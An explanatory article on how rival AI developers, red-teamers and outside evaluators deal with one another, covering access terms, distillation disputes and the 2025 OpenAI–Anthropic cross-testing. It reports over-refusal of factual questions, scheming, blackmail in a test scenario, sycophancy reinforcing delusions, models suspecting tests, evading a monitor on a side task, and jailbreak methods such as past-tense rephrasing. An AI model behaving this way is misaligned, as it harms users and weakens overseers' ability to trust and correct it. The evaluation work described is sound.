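# Norms of conduct between competing AI developers, red-teamers and outside evaluators

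## Who are the parties, and what does each need from the others?

Norms of conduct between competing AI developers, red-teamers and outside evaluators are the rules that these groups expect one another to follow when they test AI systems and report what they find. A developer is a company that trains frontier AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. "Frontier" has no fixed technical meaning; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers compete for customers, staff and capital. A developer cannot credibly vouch for its own product, though, and it rarely has all the expertise needed to find out what a new model can do, so it depends on people it does not employ and, to a lesser extent, on its rivals.

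These dealings are recent. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing tests for AI models. The organisation she then founded is now among the best-known evaluators. The British government has built up its testing team only since November 2023. Regulators have had little time to write rules, and the parties have mostly made their own. When parties make and enforce rules themselves, without courts or regulators, the arrangement is usually called private ordering.

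### Who tests frontier models

Researchers typically evaluate an AI system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure ability, for instance at hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model. Here, an evaluator is an outside organisation that does such work, usually under contract.

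Barnes's organisation is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. METR is funded mainly by donations and says that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses their models heavily and free of charge. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, measures what models can do in biology. Irregular evaluated the cybersecurity abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

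Governments run evaluators too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before and after release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began as the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, and that November the two institutes released their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers take part voluntarily. The UK institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives one reason to do so, which is that a state body can draw on national-security information when testing. Britain and the United States also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose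 *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) names ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union.

Red-teaming means attacking or misusing a system on purpose to find its faults. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, lists methods that include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, and long conversations that wear down its refusals. A tester who knows chemistry might write a forbidden compound in an unusual notation and see whether the model still recognises it. Evaluators under contract and developers' own staff do a good deal of red-teaming. Other red-teamers work uninvited through ordinary accounts, and their only agreement with the developer is the terms of service that every user accepts.

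### What they can give and do to one another

Rival developers can help each other test their models. Each employs people who know where a large model is likely to fail, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had such people assess the safety of each other's systems. Rivals also share a reputation. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as a case in which one failure set back an entire industry, including its safer operators. But anyone who can query a model can learn from it. A rival can use distillation, training its own model on the answers to acquire some of the first model's abilities. The first developer can close the account or sue under its terms of service. A rival that finds a fault also has a commercial motive to publicise it, and a developer that spends heavily on safety may lose ground to one that makes the same claims at less expense. A careful developer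 therefore probably needs restraint from its competitors most of all, but it has few ways to compel it.

A developer gives a contracted evaluator access in exchange for credibility. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model questions and read the answers, as any customer can. Gray-box access also shows some of the model's inner workings, such as the reasoning it writes out before it answers. White-box access gives access to everything, including the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only black-box access. In return, the developer gets a check on its in-house tests, a different method, or expertise it lacks. The UK and US government institutes, for example, have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The developer also gets an outside statement, which is worth something only if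 readers believe the evaluator was free to say the opposite.

Evaluators may not have that freedom, because the developer decides who gets access and for how long. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, and that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four. Under AEF-1, a standard of "minimum operating conditions" that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty business days. The AI Security Institute's early estimate is that a few days are enough only for automated tests, which it treats as a light first pass, while a full expert red-teaming exercise can take several weeks. SecureBio's case does not seem unusual. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days'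 notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, attributed the hurry to the companies having "all the bargaining power".

An evaluator has some power over a developer too. It learns things the developer would hate to see in public, and it can leak them, publish them or decline to work with the company again. Developers therefore ask for a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the signer to reveal specified information without consent. Some evaluators work hard to show that they can keep a secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which developer it belongs to, and they refer to it by codename.

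An evaluator who keeps a fault secret leaves the public no better off than if there had been no test. The usual compromise is redaction, the removal of certain information from a report before publication. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote a private report for each company, and needed the companies' approval to use non-public evidence. Some redaction protects the public. In a piece summarised by the AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold data on biological or chemical hazards and details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing such material could help criminals, and it could also spoil the test, because later models may be trained on the questions. Readers of a redacted report can seldom tell whether a missing passage would have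 been dangerous to publish or only embarrassing to the company.

Developers and outside evaluators communicate through individual employees, who have their own reasons to be careful. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An evaluator whose contacts will not talk loses part of its access, regardless of its contract.

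Uninvited red-teamers have none of this to negotiate over. They can offer the developer a finding, and they can publish it with or without warning. The developer can thank them, ignore them, suspend their accounts or sue. Honest research and theft may look identical to the developer, which creates a difficulty for both sides. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described attacks he had used to evaluate models. Some extracted personal information from a model's training data, and others stole parts of a commercial language model. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) records broad agreement among the speakers that such testers need a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue someone who tests a system in good faith under stated rules, or not to suspend their account. In the view of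 the workshop's organisers, general-purpose AI lacked the legal protections and paid bounties that software security has long had for people who report flaws. The case for limits is that a blanket promise would leave nobody to pay for damage done by a careless tester. Brundage and colleagues therefore want safe harbors only for people who follow established good practice.

Tests can also affect people who never agreed to them, such as those whose personal details are involved in Carlini's first kind of attack. The matter became more pressing after the summer of 2026, when a series of AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected. These outsiders offer the other parties no access or findings. They need tests to stay within their bounds and someone to tell them promptly if one does not. Their remedies are the ordinary ones of complaint, publicity and the courts.

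### Norms, contract terms, pledges and laws

A norm is a rule that people expect one another to keep and penalise one another for breaking. For example, people expect evaluators to disclose their ties to the companies they assess. METR has disclosed that its free use of models and its work on unreleased ones give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate it from the inside. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. Neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release, and NPR reported the omission. The penalty here is bad publicity, which may be mild, but readers and other evaluators can impose it without anyone's permission.

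A contract term binds only those who have agreed to it, and in principle they can ask a court to enforce it. The standard example is an evaluator's duty of confidentiality under an NDA. A voluntary pledge is a public promise that nobody has a legal right to enforce. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and the state enforces it. The European Union's AI Act is a law, but NPR reports that it only recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators and does not require it.

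A developer can break one kind of rule while keeping others. OpenAI gave SecureBio four days when the two had agreed on five. Giving all five would have kept the agreement but still fallen fifteen days short of AEF-1's figure. It is doubtful that AEF-1 is a norm yet. Several evaluators have adopted it, but a developer that disregards it risks little beyond having the shortfall published. It may still matter later, because Brundage and colleagues expect early habits of access and disclosure to work as "soft law" and to shape what regulators can realistically demand.

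### Why no neutral tribunal exists

Accountants who audit American public companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that Congress established in 2002 after a series of scandals. It sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines auditors for misconduct. AI evaluation has no equivalent, but Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. They also propose the accreditation scheme itself, which does not exist either. The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group, and evaluators adopt AEF-1 voluntarily. Even a strong professional body for evaluators would address only half the problem, because it would have no authority over a developer that cut a test short.

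A judge would also have no agreed standard to apply. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with developers or what goes into their reports. On the developers' side, the Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Before its change of name, the UK institute wrote that the science was "too nascent" for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. A developer that dislikes a finding can therefore reply that the test was poor, and it will sometimes be right. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR how difficult it is to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test.

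Courts could still enforce the contracts, but neither developers nor evaluators have much reason to sue. Evaluations typically take place under what Brundage and colleagues call "bespoke, confidential contracts", whose terms regulators and the public rarely see. A lawsuit could make public those terms, and perhaps the findings, which the developer wanted to keep confidential. An evaluator that sued would be suing one of the few companies that could give it frontier models to test in the future. Because lawsuits are rare, there is little precedent for how to interpret a disputed clause. Government institutes have the backing of the state, but they can't substitute for courts because they test by agreement with developers, who can withdraw their consent.

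## What may a developer do with a rival's model?

A developer normally gets access to a rival's model the way any other customer does. It opens an account, accepts the terms of service and sends in questions, often through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. It can use the answers to compare the rival's model with its own, probe the rival's safety training, get help with its own programming, or train a new model. Most developers forbid the last of these uses in their terms, but they have written much less about the others.

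### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's business customers accept its Commercial Terms. ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues companies' terms, dates the version below to 17 June 2025. OpenAI's business customers sign the OpenAI Services Agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a companion document updated on 13 November, still refers to that agreement and overrides it where the two conflict. Individual ChatGPT users instead accept OpenAI's Terms of Use, the current version of which took effect on 1 January 2026. Meta, unusually, let anyone download the weights of its Llama 4 models, under a licence dated April 2025.

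| Terms | Building competing products | Training on the answers | Benchmarking and safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Commercial Terms | No access "to build a competing product or service" | Forbidden for "competing AI models" | Not mentioned in the clause |
| OpenAI, Services Agreement | Restricts competing AI models only | Forbidden for competing models, "except for a Permitted Exception" | Not mentioned in the clause |
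| OpenAI, Terms of Use | Restricts competing AI models only | No use of answers "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | No bypassing of "safety mitigations"; no automatic extraction of answers |
| Google, Gemini API terms | No use "to develop models that compete with the Services" | Falls under the same words | Not mentioned in the clause |
| Meta, Llama 4 licence | Allowed, but companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Allowed if the name of any model released as a result begins with "Llama" | Not mentioned in the clause |

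xAI's terms are similar to OpenAI's, at least according to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, which the company published in August 2026 during a dispute with xAI's owner.

The differences in wording matter most for programming. Suppose an engineer at another AI company asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to fix a bug in the software that trains the company's own chatbot. On a plain reading this breaches Anthropic's clause, because the engineer is using Claude to build a competing product, even though none of Claude's answers becomes training data. OpenAI's wording is more open to argument. It restricts what customers do with "Output", meaning the model's answers, and corrected code is an answer that helps to "develop" a model. But a lawyer could reply that the clause is about training. The "Permitted Exception" doesn't settle the matter. An older version of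 the business terms (OpenAI, 2023) allowed customers to use answers to develop models that mainly classify or organise data, but a chatbot isn't that kind of model.

Read literally, Anthropic's clause would also apply to many ordinary customers, because they use Claude to build AI assistants that compete with it in some way. In practice, Anthropic chooses when to invoke the clause. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic may also suspend a customer's access without liability.

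None of the competing-use clauses mentions benchmarking or safety testing, but some other rules restrict both. A tester who tries to jailbreak ChatGPT from an ordinary account is trying to bypass its safety mitigations. One who uses a script to run a thousand test questions through the same account is extracting answers automatically. A developer with API access avoids the second problem, because APIs are meant for automated use, but still can't be sure that it may test at all. A company that learns from a benchmark that its model is worse than Claude at coding will presumably work on coding, and Anthropic could then say that the company used Claude to build a competing product.

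### How Anthropic cut off OpenAI

News broke on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic did so because OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while testing the soon-to-be-released GPT-5. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". WIRED reported that OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and, as The Decoder summarised the report, requests involving child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. The results helped OpenAI see how its own models behaved under similar conditions and adjust them.

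OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, defended the company's conduct, telling WIRED that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". She said OpenAI respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing, given that OpenAI's own API remained open to Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reproduces her statement and Nulty's assurance that Anthropic would still give OpenAI API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which he called "standard practice across the industry".

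The two companies were partly talking about different things. Nulty complained that OpenAI's technical staff were using Anthropic's coding tools before a product launch, while Wong defended evaluating other companies' systems. Both could be right, since OpenAI could have run legitimate comparisons and also used Claude for engineering help. How much of each it did is not public.

The episode arguably shows that safety testing is a recognised exception. Anthropic affirmed such testing even while penalising the company that benefits from it, when it had good reason to be strict. Both companies called the practice standard across the industry, and they tested each other's models by agreement in the same year.

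The exception is weak, however. Anthropic announced it through a spokesperson and did not include it in its terms, so OpenAI would have trouble enforcing it. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic had not fully clarified what would happen to OpenAI's access for this work. Anthropic also decides what counts as an evaluation, which is hard to define. One possible rule would let a tester keep scores and descriptions of failures but not train on the rival's answers. That would protect most safety work, but it would also permit everything short of training, including close comparisons of coding ability that help a company catch up. A stricter rule against using the results to improve the tester's own model would defeat the purpose, because a developer compares models' responses to questions about self-harm in order to correct its own model.

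The large American developers probably have a norm that rivals may test one another's models. The norm depends on permission from the model's owner, who can narrow or withdraw it. A developer planning a sensitive test would do well to get that permission in writing first.

### How distillation works

The competing-use clauses exist largely to prevent distillation. Suppose a developer wants its own model, the "student", to program better, and a rival's model, the "teacher", already programs well. The developer collects many programming tasks, sends each one to the teacher, and stores the answer along with any reasoning the teacher shows. It then discards the poor answers, for instance by running each program and keeping only those that work, and trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers.

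A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Take a task *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, to reduce the quantity

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where p_θ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the task and the answer so far. The quantity is small when the student would have been likely to write what the teacher wrote. After enough examples, the student handles new tasks in much the same way as the teacher. The developer tests it, sees where it is still weak, and sends the teacher more tasks of that kind.

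Distillation is cheaper than the original research because the teacher's developer has already paid for the experiments and human feedback that produced good answers. The student's developer needs many of those answers but doesn't need the teacher's weights. A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it did not choose, which contain a lot of extra information. An outside customer usually gets little more than the text.

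Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and gives the example of developers who distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to companies that distil someone else's model.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic does not allow the use of Claude in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026).

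*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* reports that MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, concentrated on programming by AI agents and coordinating the tools they use. Moonshot had more than 3.4 million, on agents' reasoning, tool use and coding. DeepSeek had more than 150,000, aimed at the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer. DeepSeek is the best known of the three in the West, but it accounted for only about 1 per cent of these exchanges. Anthropic said the traffic came through commercial proxy services that ran large clusters of accounts.

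The totals alone are limited evidence, because they average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily send. Anthropic's case therefore depends on how well it linked the accounts to one another and to the three companies, and on what the questions were about. Outsiders cannot check the counts because Anthropic holds the records, and Anthropic cannot see what happened to the answers because any training took place on the other companies' computers. Still, thousands of false accounts used to ask about the most commercially valuable abilities are hard to explain as ordinary use, and 13 million exchanges are far more than a benchmark needs. Volume is weaker evidence against DeepSeek, since a large testing programme might produce 150,000 exchanges. The three companies do not appear to have responded publicly.

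Even if the account is accurate, it is not obvious what kind of wrong it describes. Anthropic wrote that the companies extracted Claude's abilities "illicitly", which The Hacker News changed to "illegally". Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime, although obtaining access under a false identity may raise other legal questions. Theft is not quite the right word either, because according to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's terms give the customer ownership of Claude's answers and transfer any interest Anthropic has in them. A customer who trains a competing model on those answers is breaking a promise about how to use its own property, but someone who finds them in a public dataset has made no such promise. To limit this gap, Anthropic forbids customers to help third parties try to build a competitor, but that rule still binds only the customer.

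Developers can also be accused of doing something similar themselves, since they trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's accusation alongside the industry's standard practices and copyright disputes, and a Slashdot commenter had made the same point about Anthropic and OpenAI the year before. The usual defence is that a customer of Claude agreed to its terms, whereas a company that reads a public web page has agreed to nothing. This difference is real but limited, because many websites also have terms that forbid automated copying. A developer that dismisses those terms but treats its own as binding needs a further reason.

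A statement that appears to come from Anthropic, discussed on the technology forum Hacker News in August 2026, gives two reasons for barring customers from training competing models on Claude. The first is commercial. These customers are using Anthropic's "infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors". The second is safety. Anthropic puts effort into testing Claude and making it harmless, and the statement implies that a copy may have Claude's abilities without its safeguards. One user asked whether the safety argument holds. It seems more persuasive for some abilities than for others. A copied ability to hack is dangerous without safeguards, but a copied ability to format spreadsheets hardly is, and the clause covers both. Another user thought it hopeless to try to stop the practice because it is already so widespread.

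A company can benefit from distillation done by another company. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report, says that the American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, which nobody has shown, Cursor may have benefited from Claude without breaking any agreement with Anthropic. The CNBC report concerned an investigation by two US House committees. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. The committees proposed, among other things, lawful access to advanced American models for training, which would in effect be a licence to distil.

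### OpenAI and Cursor

American companies distil one another's models too. OpenAI says that Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The violation was distillation, and it became important when SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, bought Cursor, whose AI coding program offers models from several developers. The sale closed on 14 August. Shah and Kalia, reporting for Reuters, put the price at $60 billion in shares.

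On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract under which it supplied Cursor, and proposed to shut off access on 12 November 2026. Until then it would provide no new models, including Astra, which it was about to release. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided for. It said it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to its terms, citing xAI's distillation and the conduct of Twitter, which, like xAI, is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI said Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over.

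Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had relied on OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less".

OpenAI did not go through with the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access, and according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* it set no new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the product now includes all GPT-6 models, even Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. OpenAI says the agreement puts stronger protections around the use of its models and their answers, and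 that technical progress by both companies made it possible. It has not described the protections, and neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

Anthropic's August 2025 notice to OpenAI looks much more like a punishment than a simple refusal to deal. A supplier may stop dealing with a competitor for ordinary business reasons, and within the limits of competition law it does not need to show misconduct. Anthropic's ban on the use of Claude in China is broadly this kind of refusal, since it applies to every company there regardless of its conduct. When a supplier instead cuts off a customer for breaking its terms, other customers can learn which conduct to avoid. Anthropic named a breach by OpenAI itself and promised to preserve access for a use it considered legitimate.

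OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of wrongdoing, and it praised Cursor's team. It relied on a right to cancel after a sale, which it could have used even if the buyer had no history of breaches. The breaches it described were by other companies under the same owner, and it used them to predict what SpaceX would do. The notice was therefore a precaution, but it also had a commercial motive. IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into a competitive tool and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding product. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor after the deadline by paying OpenAI directly through their own accounts. This would have let OpenAI monitor each account separately, but the models' answers would still have appeared in a SpaceX product.

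The settlement fits either explanation. If OpenAI was mainly worried about distillation, it would have asked for stronger protections on the use of its answers. But according to Clubic, TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent OpenAI space in data centres, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. OpenAI has not explained why it trusted SpaceX in December after refusing to in August.

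## What happens when rivals test each other's models and share safety information?

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement. Each ran its in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between labs. The dispute over OpenAI's use of Claude Code became public after the tests but before the reports were published.

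### How the 2025 exercise worked

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the interface that Anthropic's tools support best. GPT-5 was not yet available.

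Both companies used the public API, and each relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models so that the other could finish its tests. These filters are separate from the model and can block a dangerous request or answer regardless of what the model would do. A tester who asks for bomb-making instructions with the filters on may learn only that the filters work, while relaxing them lets the tester see whether the model itself would answer. The results therefore describe the models rather than the products built on them. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) warn in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that many of their findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which may have extra instructions and filters.

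The two companies put models in difficult, artificial situations to see what the models were inclined to do. Neither tried to estimate how often harm would occur in ordinary use.

### What OpenAI found in Claude

Claude was good at keeping to an operator's instructions when a user pushed against them. In one test, the user tried to extract a password from the hidden instructions, for instance by asking for an acrostic poem that spelled it out. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In longer conversations where the user tried to talk the model out of its instructions, Claude did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than OpenAI's other models.

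The jailbreak results were less clear. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and tried about 20 variations of each, such as translating it or adding distracting instructions. Claude scored somewhat lower than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which often marked a polite redirection as a failure to refuse. However, both Claude models did sometimes answer a harmful question if the user put it in the past tense, as though asking about history, and o3 resisted this trick better.

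OpenAI was most critical of how Claude handled factual questions. With web browsing turned off, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in some tests. On a set of short factual questions, they refused about a third of those on history, but Opus 4 refused 62 per cent of those on music and Sonnet 4 refused 81 per cent. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, so they gave more correct answers but also made up more. o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, which suggests that they differed mainly in how often they guessed.

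OpenAI also tested for scheming in 13 simulated jobs that it had designed with Apollo Research, running each one 100 times. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and later finds that using it would produce a much better result. On average, the two companies' models showed almost no difference. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, which makes a low rate of scheming harder to trust, because a model may be behaving well only because it suspects it is being tested.

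### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic did most of its testing with an automated auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 that played the user and invented scenarios from 250 short prompts. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude graded the conversations, in nearly all cases without information about which model it was grading.

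GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly on misuse. When the operator's instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed help with drug recipes, spyware and plans for attacks on sporting events, and a simple direct request was usually enough. In one conversation GPT-4.1 advised a wealth manager on the savings of a 68-year-old retired widow who was worried about volatility. It recommended putting 55 per cent in shares and 30 per cent in alternative investments, which would have roughly tripled the firm's fees. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it resisted more and often needed a more elaborate pretext.

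The reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most of these tests, though it refused harmless requests more often, in about 4 per cent of transcripts against less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. It was also the only model that did not have a problem with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially prone to a serious form, in which the model first urges a user with apparent delusions to seek help and then, after a few turns, starts to encourage the delusions. But when a second auditor, working without prepared scenarios, investigated each model 50 times, o3 was no more resistant to misuse than Claude. In a fictional scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, o3 took it in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Anthropic had to change the scenario for these two models, so their figures cannot be compared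 with those of the others.

One result went against Anthropic. Claude succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's models in a test of whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring program noticing. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to its own tools, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns and may have handicapped o3 and o4-mini most.

### How far the results can be trusted

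Both companies warned, with good reason, against exact comparisons. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only set-up built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, often by announcing a tool call and then not making it. An engineer who knew OpenAI's models well would probably have avoided these errors.

OpenAI's tests had a different bias. Its staff had found many of the hostile prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then reused them on Claude. They had also developed almost all the scheming scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Such tests are hardest on the models they were developed against and may miss weaknesses that only Claude has. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. A good score on a rival's test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though a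 bad score still reflects a real failure.

It is less certain how much each company learned about its own models. OpenAI treated Anthropic's findings mostly as confirmation. It had already seen similar strengths in its reasoning models, and it said the problems Anthropic found with misuse and sycophancy generally matched its existing research priorities. It reported that GPT-5, released in August, had improved on both. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models from OpenAI's results and gained new evidence on robustness and instruction following. In Anthropic's own later tests, Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better than Opus 4 on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy. Neither company attributed a particular fix to the other's tests.

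The public may have gained more. Readers have reason to discount OpenAI's praise of o3, but Anthropic had no commercial motive to report that o3 was as well behaved as its own models. OpenAI likewise had no commercial motive to report that Claude was better at following an operator's instructions.

### The rules the two companies followed

Neither company published the agreement behind the exercise, so outsiders have to work out the rules from what the two did and said.

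| Rule | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Each tested the other's models and relaxed filters for the other | Documented |
| Released models only | All tests used public models through the public API | Documented as practice; inferred as a condition |
| Simultaneous publication | Both reports came out on 27 August 2025 | Documented |
| Results go to the rival first | Anthropic says the two exchanged results to prevent major misunderstandings | Documented |
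| A chance to reply | OpenAI responded to Anthropic's findings in its own report the same day | Inferred |
| No ranking | Both disclaimed exact comparisons, yet both showed scores side by side | Documented as a caution; a ban is unlikely |
| No dangerous details | Anthropic removed the key steps from answers about weapons and drugs | Documented for Anthropic |
| No training on the rival's answers | Both companies' ordinary terms forbid it | Inferred |

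Sharing results before publication carries some risk. The tested company can point out mistakes, but it can also press for gentler wording, and readers can't tell which happened. Anthropic still published that GPT-4.1 had explained how to turn anthrax into a weapon, so any pressure from OpenAI had limited effect.

The companies tested only released models, so neither had to show the other what it was about to sell. This also meant the tests came too late to delay a release. Millions of people were already using GPT-4o when Anthropic examined it. Each developer's own staff and outside evaluators were still responsible for finding faults before release.

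Bowman and colleagues wrote that Anthropic expected such closely coordinated exercises to be a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought it more practical to release test materials openly, so that a rival or an outside evaluator could run them without any agreement. Anthropic was already doing so with several of the tests it had used on OpenAI's models. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. That widened the cooperation to a third developer, though it may not have included testing one another's models.

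### Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Passing on a warning takes much less effort than testing a rival's model. The main channel for warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before March 2025, it had arranged for researchers at other member firms to hear about OpenAI's threat reports and jailbreaks that Anthropic published. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement, signed by all the members that month, to share such information more regularly.

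The agreement covers three categories of information. "Vulnerabilities" are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a working jailbreak. "Threats" are attempts to access a model without authorisation or manipulate it, and members can share details of who is responsible and how those people operate. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or acting autonomously.

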